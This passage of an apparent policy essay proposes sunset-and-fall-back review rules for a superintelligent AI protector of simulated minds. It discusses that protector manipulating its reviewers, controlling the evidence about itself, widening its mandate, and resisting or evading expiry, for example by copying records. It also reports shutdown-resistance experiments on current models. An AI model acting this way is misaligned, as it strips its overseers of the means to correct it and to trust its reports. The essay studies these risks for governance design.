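Here the temporary provision limits the AI, so an expiry date would have the opposite effect from the one Goertzel wanted. If nobody acted by the date, the AI would be under less oversight. Open-ended wording is safer for such a limit, although it leaves Anthropic to judge when the phase is over.

### Institutions that do not wear out

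Institutions have usually changed or ended over time, even without expiry dates. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI could remove much of this natural limit and let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. The institution could store a detailed statement of its goals in many digital copies and correct any errors. AI systems that never age could keep interpreting and applying those goals. An institution with no serious rival could also prevent outside disruption.

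Finnveden and colleagues list what has made institutions unstable in the past, including foreign intervention, the aging and death of leaders, and technological or social change. Expiry dates have often needed similar changes to be effective. Britain dropped exclusion orders and 28-day detention after elections brought in new governments, and Congress ended bulk collection of phone records after an insider leaked the program. If a protector made such events rarer, a scheduled expiry might be one of the few remaining chances for change, but reviewers would have fewer outside events to help them use it.

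### Will the protector stop?

Legislators can close a state agency by no longer paying its staff, but a protector that controls its own robots and inspection systems would stop only if it accepted the decision or someone else could switch it off. Otherwise, an expiry date would have no effect, however well sunset clauses have worked in legislatures. Even a protector that would comply differs from an agency in five ways that affect how well a review would work.

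### Reviewers who cannot win the argument

A superintelligent protector might be able to persuade its reviewers of almost anything. Suppose that half the powers up for renewal deserve it, and that an ordinary agency wins renewal for nine in ten of the deserving powers and three in ten of the others. Three-quarters of the renewed powers would then deserve renewal, so the reviewers' decision would be some evidence that a power is sound. If a protector could win renewal for 99% of both the deserving and the undeserving powers, only half of the renewed powers would deserve it, the same share as before the review. The decision would then be no evidence that a power is sound, even if the reviewers were sincerely convinced each time.

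Goertzel argues that power need not corrupt the Nanny, because corruption by power is a feature of human psychology, not of intelligent systems in general. But even without wanting power for its own sake, a protector that sincerely wanted to stop torture would have good reason to argue for every power that helped. Yudkowsky's Last Judge would also be vulnerable to persuasion, because restricting the judge to a yes-or-no answer does not restrict what the judge sees beforehand.

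This weakens expiry, but it weakens repeal and review clauses more. Opponents of a permanent power must win an argument against the protector to repeal it, whereas they can let a temporary power expire just by withholding their votes. Reviewers could decide in advance to ignore the protector's arguments, but they would then miss its correct warnings.

### Evidence from the party under review

Legislators already struggle when an agency controls the evidence, as Congress did with the phone records program until Snowden's leak. A protector might have no human staff to leak anything, and its copies might all share its goals. Outside inspectors would probably need its help to learn what had happened inside millions of simulations.

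Even honestly reported evidence could be hard to interpret. If the protector found no torture for 20 years, its inspections might have deterred torture, or nobody might have wanted to commit it. Roberts and Ginsburg disagreed over advance approval under the Voting Rights Act for much the same reason. Reviewers could learn more by suspending inspections somewhere, but people there might be tortured as a result.

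Expiry is a weaker safeguard when reviewers rely on the protector's evidence. A deadline still gives them some leverage, since they can refuse to renew a power until they get evidence they can check themselves. They would have to insist on such evidence in advance, which the Knesset seldom did with its temporary laws.

### A renewal that the protector writes

Intelsat shows that a body can help prepare its own replacement without controlling the result. The committee that ran Intelsat under the interim terms wrote the December 1968 report setting out options for the definitive terms. The United States held a majority of the committee's votes but still lost its dominant position. Japan and Australia submitted a compromise proposal, and an international working group drafted an agreement from it.

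The communities might find it much harder to write a competing text. The protector would understand the law, the technology and the other communities better than any human drafter, so people would be tempted to let it do the drafting. Forethought expects advanced AI to help design the government that replaces an interim project. Goertzel suggests that the Nanny itself might think of a better condition for giving up control.

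Romer and Rosenthal's theory suggests that expiry would be dangerous if the protector's whole mandate ended at once, because the communities could not accept being left without a protector. Oregon's school officials had to guess how much voters would tolerate, and they sometimes guessed wrong. A superintelligent drafter might know exactly how much each community would concede to keep its people safe, and could ask for that much every time.

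The danger is smaller if the communities can accept the fall-back or if someone else can write a serious alternative. Another AI could help write one, but only if it were nearly as capable as the protector and did not share its interest in renewal.

### Decades of change between reviews

According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI that speeds up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years and bring hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. If a century's progress took four years, a yearly review would cover 25 years of change. The last two terms of advance approval under the Voting Rights Act were also set at 25 years each, and the coverage formula went badly out of date during them.

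This raises a problem for Forethought's own draft treaty, which allows the interim terms to last up to five years after AGI. At the same pace, more than a century's worth of change could take place under rules meant to be provisional. Waiting would teach people a great deal about what the definitive terms should say, but many of the decisions that most needed good rules might already have been made.

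Speed therefore weakens expiry, and shorter terms only partly solve the problem. Congress ignored its six-monthly reviews of national emergencies for decades, and more frequent votes would also create more chances for an accidental lapse. If each monthly vote had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one, the chance of at least one lapse over 20 years, or 240 votes, would be about 21%.

An expiry date can end an ongoing inspection program, but it does not directly affect an intervention that the protector starts and finishes between two reviews. A protector that can act in seconds could do this under any practical review interval.

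### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Gersen's argument from learning holds only if a later decision can correct an earlier one. If Congress discovers that a tax credit doesn't work, it can let the credit end and lose only money. If the protector wrongly deletes a mind or breaks up a community, a review the following year comes too late to undo the harm. Powers to do such things need a check before the protector uses them, which an expiry date cannot provide.

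Irreversibility also strengthens the case for putting expiry dates on the protector's implementing powers. Finnveden and colleagues' argument implies that a mistaken power, once permanent, could last indefinitely. An expiry date at least leaves a chance to correct it, provided that renewal doesn't remove the date, as it did for 14 provisions of the Patriot Act.

For the floor itself, the same feature makes expiry dangerous, because no later renewal could undo torture that people suffered during a lapse.

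Goertzel's plan has another version of this danger, because the expiry itself could be irreversible. The Nanny would have to give control to a more intelligent AI by a fixed date, and people could not take control back if they regretted the change, so the expiry date would protect them only if they could live safely under the new AI.

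## A review scheme that lets powers expire and keeps the protections

The floor and the protector's implementing powers need opposite treatment, so the following scheme gives every implementing power an expiry date and the floor none. The scheme is based on evidence about legislatures, courts and the UN, none of which has ever had to review a superintelligent AI. Nobody has tried it, and its numbers are illustrative.

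### Why the floor should not need renewal

Suppose the communities had to renew the floor every ten years, and each review carried a 2% chance of an accidental lapse, perhaps because talks ran out of time. Over 500 years the floor would face 50 reviews, and the chance of at least one lapse would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

The 2% is an assumption, but Congress has let federal flood insurance lapse eight times since 2010. Even a risk of one in a thousand at each review would add up to about 5% over 50 reviews. A three-day lapse could also last more than eight years for its victims if they were simulated minds running 1,000 times faster than human brains.

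Renewal would also give opponents a chance to end the floor deliberately. The UN sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but from 2009 a panel of experts investigated violations under a mandate that the Security Council had to renew. By 2024 Russia was importing North Korean shells and missiles in breach of the sanctions, and the panel had begun to report on this. *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea* (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024) reports that Russia first proposed that the council should have to renew the sanctions themselves every year, which would have let Russia veto them. *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (Davenport, 2024) adds that China supported the idea and the United States rejected it. Russia then vetoed the panel's renewal. The panel closed on 30 April 2024, but the sanctions stayed binding because they did not depend on that vote.

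The communities can still change the floor of protections, but only slowly. Suppose 100 communities share an assembly of 120 votes, with one vote for each community and 20 for created and simulated minds. Renewing a power takes 72 votes, or three-fifths. Changing the floor takes 96 votes, or four-fifths, on two occasions five years apart, and both times these must include a majority of the 20 votes for created and simulated minds. Each proposal may change only one protection. Adding a protection is as hard as removing one, because too many protections would leave the communities little to decide for themselves.

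Created minds have 20 votes, however many of them exist. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* suggests that such minds may be entitled to democratic representation, which present institutions could not provide. The same blog's *Three kinds of digital minds governance* notes that they might multiply rapidly to gain votes. A fixed number removes that incentive. Minds that can speak for themselves choose ten of the representatives, and independent advocates fill the other ten seats on behalf of minds that cannot, including any whose owner has silenced them. Neither the protector nor the owners of the computers choose any of the 20.

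### Powers that narrow when they expire

Each implementing power has its own expiry date, and the dates fall in different years.

| Power | First expires | Fall-back |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection: check every simulation for suffering, open its records and keep them for five years | Year 10 | Check every simulation for torture, and open records only with an outside panel's approval |
| Intervention: stop a simulation, seize the computers and bar the owner from running others | Year 13 | Stop the torture and move the victim to safety |
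| Help with leaving: provide transport and teach children about other communities | Year 16 | Provide transport for anyone who asks to leave |

Each renewal lasts up to ten years. If no renewal passes, the power shrinks to its fall-back, which has no expiry date. Changing a fall-back requires the same procedure as changing the floor, since opponents could otherwise weaken the fall-back and then let the power expire.

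The fall-back for inspection limits what the protector may look for and keep, but it still covers every simulation. Random checks would intrude less but protect far fewer minds. If the protector checked one simulation in ten each month, someone who tortured a mind for a month would have a 90% chance of escaping notice, and a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that month as 82 years.

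The North Korean case shows why the fall-back must name some means of enforcement. The sanctions survived the veto but lost the panel that monitored them, much as the Voting Rights Act's permanent ban lost its quickest means of enforcement in 2013. Eleven countries set up a substitute panel in October 2024. Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that the substitute had published two reports by then, and that some council members seem to think it carries less authority than a body the council had created.

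A fall-back must also take effect without a vote, as the old UN sanctions on Iran did in 2025. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* reports that the drafters of the 2015 resolution deliberately made the return of sanctions impossible to veto. *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) reports that the proposal to continue relief got four of the nine votes it needed. Russia disputed the trigger. A fixed date gives the losing side less to contest than a finding that another party broke its promises.

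If a law doesn't say what happens when legislators fail to agree on renewal, power passes to whoever can act alone. All of Idaho's administrative rules expire every 1 July unless the legislature extends them, which it had always done with a single bill at the end of its session until that bill failed in 2019. Davlin (2019) explains that the two chambers were quarrelling over how to approve rules. One chamber's vote was enough to keep a rule, and the House wanted to require both, so that legislators would have more control. The deadlock instead let the governor decide which rules to keep. At the start of that year, Idaho had 8,278 pages of rules in 736 chapters (Office of the Governor of Idaho, *Governor Little outlines process to keep administrative rules in effect*, 2019). The governor reissued 595 chapters as temporary rules (Idaho Education News, *Little republishes administrative rules*,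 2019). In a similar deadlock over the protector's powers, the protector would be best placed to fill the gap.

Because the fall-back still enforces the floor, an accidental lapse does much less damage. Three powers with ten-year terms would come up for renewal about 150 times in 500 years. At a 2% risk each time, the communities should expect about three accidental lapses, each leaving them with a narrower power until they agreed on a new one. Terms could therefore be much shorter than ten years, as they would need to be if technology changed as fast as Forethought expects.

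### How a renewal works

1. Two years before the date, outside reviewers begin to examine the power. They answer only three questions: what torture the power uncovered, whether the fall-back would have found it, and what else the protector used the power for.
2. The protector submits written evidence, including raw data that outsiders can check. It may not draft the renewal or any amendment.
3. An independent office drafts the renewal, and a group of communities may put forward one rival text.
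4. The assembly votes on that power alone. No text may deal with a second power or any other subject.
5. If neither text passes, the assembly may pass one stopgap extension of up to 90 days.
6. If the power still expires, a savings clause lets the protector finish inquiries it has already opened into named simulations, for up to six months. It may not open new ones under the old power.

The limits on stopgaps are meant to prevent repeated extensions like those of flood insurance, and the limits on savings clauses are meant to keep powers from continuing after they expire, as surveillance did under Section 702. The ban on drafting keeps the protector from exploiting fear of a lapse, and a modest fall-back makes that fear harder for any drafter to exploit, as in the three-party example.

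### Readings of the floor that lapse

The protector's interpretations of what the floor forbids also expire. Each new interpretation ends after one year unless 72 votes ratify it. During that year, the protector may pause a simulation based on the interpretation, but it may not delete or alter a mind. If the interpretation lapses, the last ratified meaning applies again. The same rule covers interpretations that narrow what the floor forbids, such as a claim that torture doesn't count if the owner later erases the victim's memory.

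Colorado treats its agencies' rules similarly. The Colorado General Assembly's *Administrative Rule Review* explains that a rule adopted between 1 November and the following 31 October expires on the 15 May after that period unless the legislature postpones the date. Legislative staff check only whether the agency had the authority to make the rule, whether a statute authorizes the rule, and whether the rule conflicts with a statute. The agency can defend a doubtful rule at a hearing, but a committee of legislators decides and introduces the bill to postpone expiry.

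Colorado's review does stop some rules. In 2021 the legislature let several expire, including rules on air pollution permits, because they conflicted with statute or lacked authority, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Rule Review Bill*. The *Annual Rule Review Bill* (2024) also listed exceptions. But Colorado deals with a year's rules in one bill, and the 2026 bill extended the rules of 20 departments without naming any exception. Staff may have found nothing wrong, or agencies may have corrected the faults beforehand. Unlike Colorado's review, the scheme requires a separate vote on each reading, which is practical only if the protector issues few of them.

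Colorado's statutes also provide that postponing a rule's expiry does not count as legislative approval of the rule and may not be used in court as evidence of what legislators intended (Colorado General Assembly's *2018 Colorado Revised Statutes* (2018)). American government lawyers made that use of the renewals of Section 215 when they defended the bulk collection of phone records. Under the scheme, a ratified reading likewise never becomes part of the floor. It lasts until the next review of the inspection power and then needs a fresh vote.

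### Boredom, then bad taste

The inspection power might widen as follows. In its first eight years, the protector finds and stops hundreds of cases of torture, and torture becomes rare. In year 9, it interprets "torture" to include extreme boredom. It wants to apply this interpretation to a mind that spent 80 years, by its own sense of time, alone in an empty room, and to a simulated village where people do the same farm work every season.

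People seem to widen a concept as its clearest cases become rare. In the experiments in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), participants judged dots on a range from blue to purple. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening, and something similar happened when they judged whether requests were unethical. This happened even when Levari and colleagues warned participants about it and paid them to resist.

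A protector may not share this human habit, but its human reviewers would. The direction of the error also depends on the task. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that people searching images usually miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Reviewers could mix earlier, settled cases in with the new ones so that clear cases never become rare. This approach follows from the experiments, but it may work less well for judging torture than for judging dots.

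In year 10 the inspection power has its first review. The reviewers report that inspections found nearly all the torture, and that the fall-back would have found most of it, but more slowly. They also report that the protector has used the boredom reading to open the records of 300 villages. The drafting office puts three questions to the assembly.

- Should the inspection power continue for ten years, with a new rule against opening records only because a life looks dull? This passes with 88 votes.
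- Does prolonged isolation that causes severe distress, and that the victim cannot leave, count as torture? The assembly ratifies this reading with 97 votes.
- Does monotonous work or a lack of entertainment count as torture? This gets 38 votes, so that part of the reading lapses, and the protector stops investigating the villages.

The result is a narrower power and a justified extension of what counts as torture. If the assembly had voted yes or no on the whole reading, it would have had to either abandon the mind in the empty room or let the protector supervise village life.

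In year 19 the protector issues a reading about taste. Some simulated people live among ugly buildings with advertising jingles playing all day, and the protector argues that this slowly damages minds that could have learned to enjoy something better. The reading gets 22 votes in year 20 and lapses.

By then the quarrel has spread to the inspection power, which expires in the same year. More than forty communities are angry about the protector's visits and want to stop it from opening any records. Others point out that stored records exposed a gang that moved its victims from one computer to another. The office's draft, which keeps the power as it is, gets 66 of the 72 votes it needs, and the rival text gets 47. The assembly passes a 90-day stopgap. In the second vote, the office's draft gets 69 votes, which is still too few.

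The inspection power then expires. The protector still checks every simulation for torture. That includes the kind of isolation the assembly ratified as torture in year 10, because the scheme keeps ratified readings in force until the assembly votes on them again. The protector closes its open inquiries within six months. If it suspects another gang, it must persuade the outside panel to open the records, which takes longer and might prolong some victims' suffering.

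| Arrangement | After year 10 | After the deadlock in year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry dates | The protector inspects for boredom | It inspects for boredom and bad taste |
| The whole mandate expires | The communities renew it, probably on the protector's terms | Torture is legal again and nobody inspects |
| The scheme | Isolation counts as torture, dull work does not | The ban and the checks continue, with less access to records |

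These votes are invented to show how the rules fit together, and real communities might vote differently. A majority that shared the protector's tastes would have ratified both readings.

### Disputes over the floor and its wording

Opponents would argue over which rules belong to the floor and which are powers. A community might claim that checks on every simulation are only a method and should expire completely. The protector might claim that its right to open records belongs to the floor because the ban on torture is useless without it. Most such cases can be settled by treating rules about what nobody may do to a person or mind as the floor, and rules about how the protector detects or responds to violations as powers. If the two sides still disagree, the assembly treats the matter as a power, and the fall-back covers whatever the floor needs.

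That leaves open who applies the test. The communities could appoint judges for fixed terms, with no role for the protector. But the judges could move the line between powers and protections in either direction, as American and German judges have done with permanent provisions. The scheme makes a dispute less damaging, but it doesn't remove the judges' power.

Mission creep could also come from new interpretations of the floor's wording. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights held that British interrogation methods in Northern Ireland were inhuman and degrading but were not torture. The court changed its approach in *Selmouni v France* (1999) without a vote by any state, saying that it could in future classify some acts of that kind as torture because the human rights convention is a "living instrument".

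The new reading probably did more good than harm, but in advance, a justified widening of "torture" looks much like the first step of mission creep. Requiring ratification lets the communities decide, but the states whose police would lose most from a stricter reading might well vote against it. The scheme will block some good readings in order to stop bad ones. A definition that requires severe suffering, with a list of settled cases, would give voters something to compare each new reading with.

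Ratification gives little protection to an unpopular minority. If 72 votes favored a reading that classed one community's religious fasts as torture, the scheme would let the protector enforce that reading until the next review. The floor could guarantee each community's right to live by its own rules short of torture, but judges would again have to decide what that right covered.

The floor might also be wrong from the start. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that human norms may not always suit digital minds, because such minds may differ from people in important ways. A floor written with human bodies in mind might miss the worst things anyone could do to a simulated mind, or forbid something harmless to it. The floor could also protect systems that don't need it. *Meditations on Digital Minds* predicts that some AI systems will fake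 interests to gain protection, and warns that over-extended protections might collapse or provoke a backlash that removes the necessary ones.

A short floor reduces both risks, and omissions matter less because each community can still protect its members further. The scheme could also schedule a review of the floor every 25 years, with the floor staying in force if nobody acts. The British record on review clauses suggests that reviewers would often miss the date. Even a thorough review might change nothing, because 25 votes could block an amendment. If the floor protected a wrong that benefited a quarter of the communities, they could keep it in place indefinitely. Schwartzberg's objection to entrenchment applies here, and the only answer is that making the floor easy to correct would also make it easy to destroy.

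### Reviewers whom the protector can persuade

Current AI systems already persuade better than experts do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, including four world champions. The AI systems also raised over three times as much for a charity as professional fundraisers did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behavior.

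The advantage seems to come mostly from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones.

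The effects also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to almost nothing.

The scheme can therefore require the protector to keep its evidence short, outsiders to check its claims before the assembly reads it, and six months to pass between the evidence and the vote. The delay also weakens honest arguments, so the reviewers' written findings should stay available throughout.

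These limits would probably work against an AI like those in the experiments, but a superintelligent protector could choose its 12 claims much better. The experiments also measured the effect of one or a few short conversations between strangers, whereas a protector might talk to every community daily for decades. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the real effect of persuasive AI may depend on how often people talk to it. No rule about evidence at a hearing would undo decades of influence. The fall-back helps somewhat, because the protector must win 72 votes to keep a broad power, while its opponents need only withhold 49.

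### A protector that will not stop

Experiments on existing AI systems give some idea of whether a protector would obey an expiry date. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, all from 2025, found ways to keep answering problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

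Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown changed this for most of the models. GPT-5 then resisted in none of the runs and o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over everything else cut its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the instructions either explained how to comply or gave the reason for the shutdown.

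Thorstad considers this weak evidence that future AI systems would resist in a catastrophe, since the task was harmless and most of the remaining trouble came from one model. It does support a modest rule that each expiry notice to the protector should specify exactly which actions must stop, which may continue and why.

The theoretical worry is harder to answer with clear instructions. Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, under which an agent will try to prevent a shutdown if it prefers what would happen without one. Similarly, a protector that cared only about stopping torture would prefer its full inspection power to the fall-back, so it would have a reason to resist losing that power. The difference would be smaller than with a shutdown, because the protector would keep running and could still enforce the ban.

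The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the shutdown button. Thorstad compares an agent that does care to his dog, which wants to keep something disgusting in its mouth but drops it when asked. A protector could similarly want to keep a power and still give it up when it expires. Its designers would have to build in that disposition before the mandate began, and nobody could confirm it by watching the protector obey when it lost nothing by obeying.

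The communities could also enforce expiry technically. Each could hold part of a cryptographic key to the stored records, much as Forethought proposes dividing an AI's weights among countries, and the key would stop working unless the assembly issued a new one. This would restrain a protector that was merely inclined to keep using its old power. No sunset clause would be enough against a superintelligent AI determined to keep its access, which could probably copy the records beforehand or talk people into giving it the key.

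### Communities that want a lapse

Some communities may vote against renewal because they want to abuse simulated minds. Russia's veto of the North Korea panel is a close parallel, since the panel's reports had begun to embarrass Russia. A group of 49 votes can end the full inspection power, but a narrower power that still checks every simulation would replace it. To weaken those checks, the group would need 96 votes, including most of the representatives of created minds, on two occasions five years apart.

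The abusers could try to capture those seats by creating thousands of minds that want whatever their owners want and having them elect the ten speaking representatives. These minds might sincerely want those things, so a test for faked interests would not exclude them. A change to the floor needs 11 of the 20 votes, so the ten advocates could then block one only if they all voted together. The scheme could instead require a majority of the advocates alone, but the communities would then have a stronger reason to interfere with how advocates are chosen.

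If nearly all the communities vote twice to permit torture, the procedure cannot stop them. Only a protector that ignored the vote could then protect the victims. But a protector willing to overrule the assembly to prevent torture might also overrule it to prevent boredom or bad taste, and the communities would have no way to make it stop.
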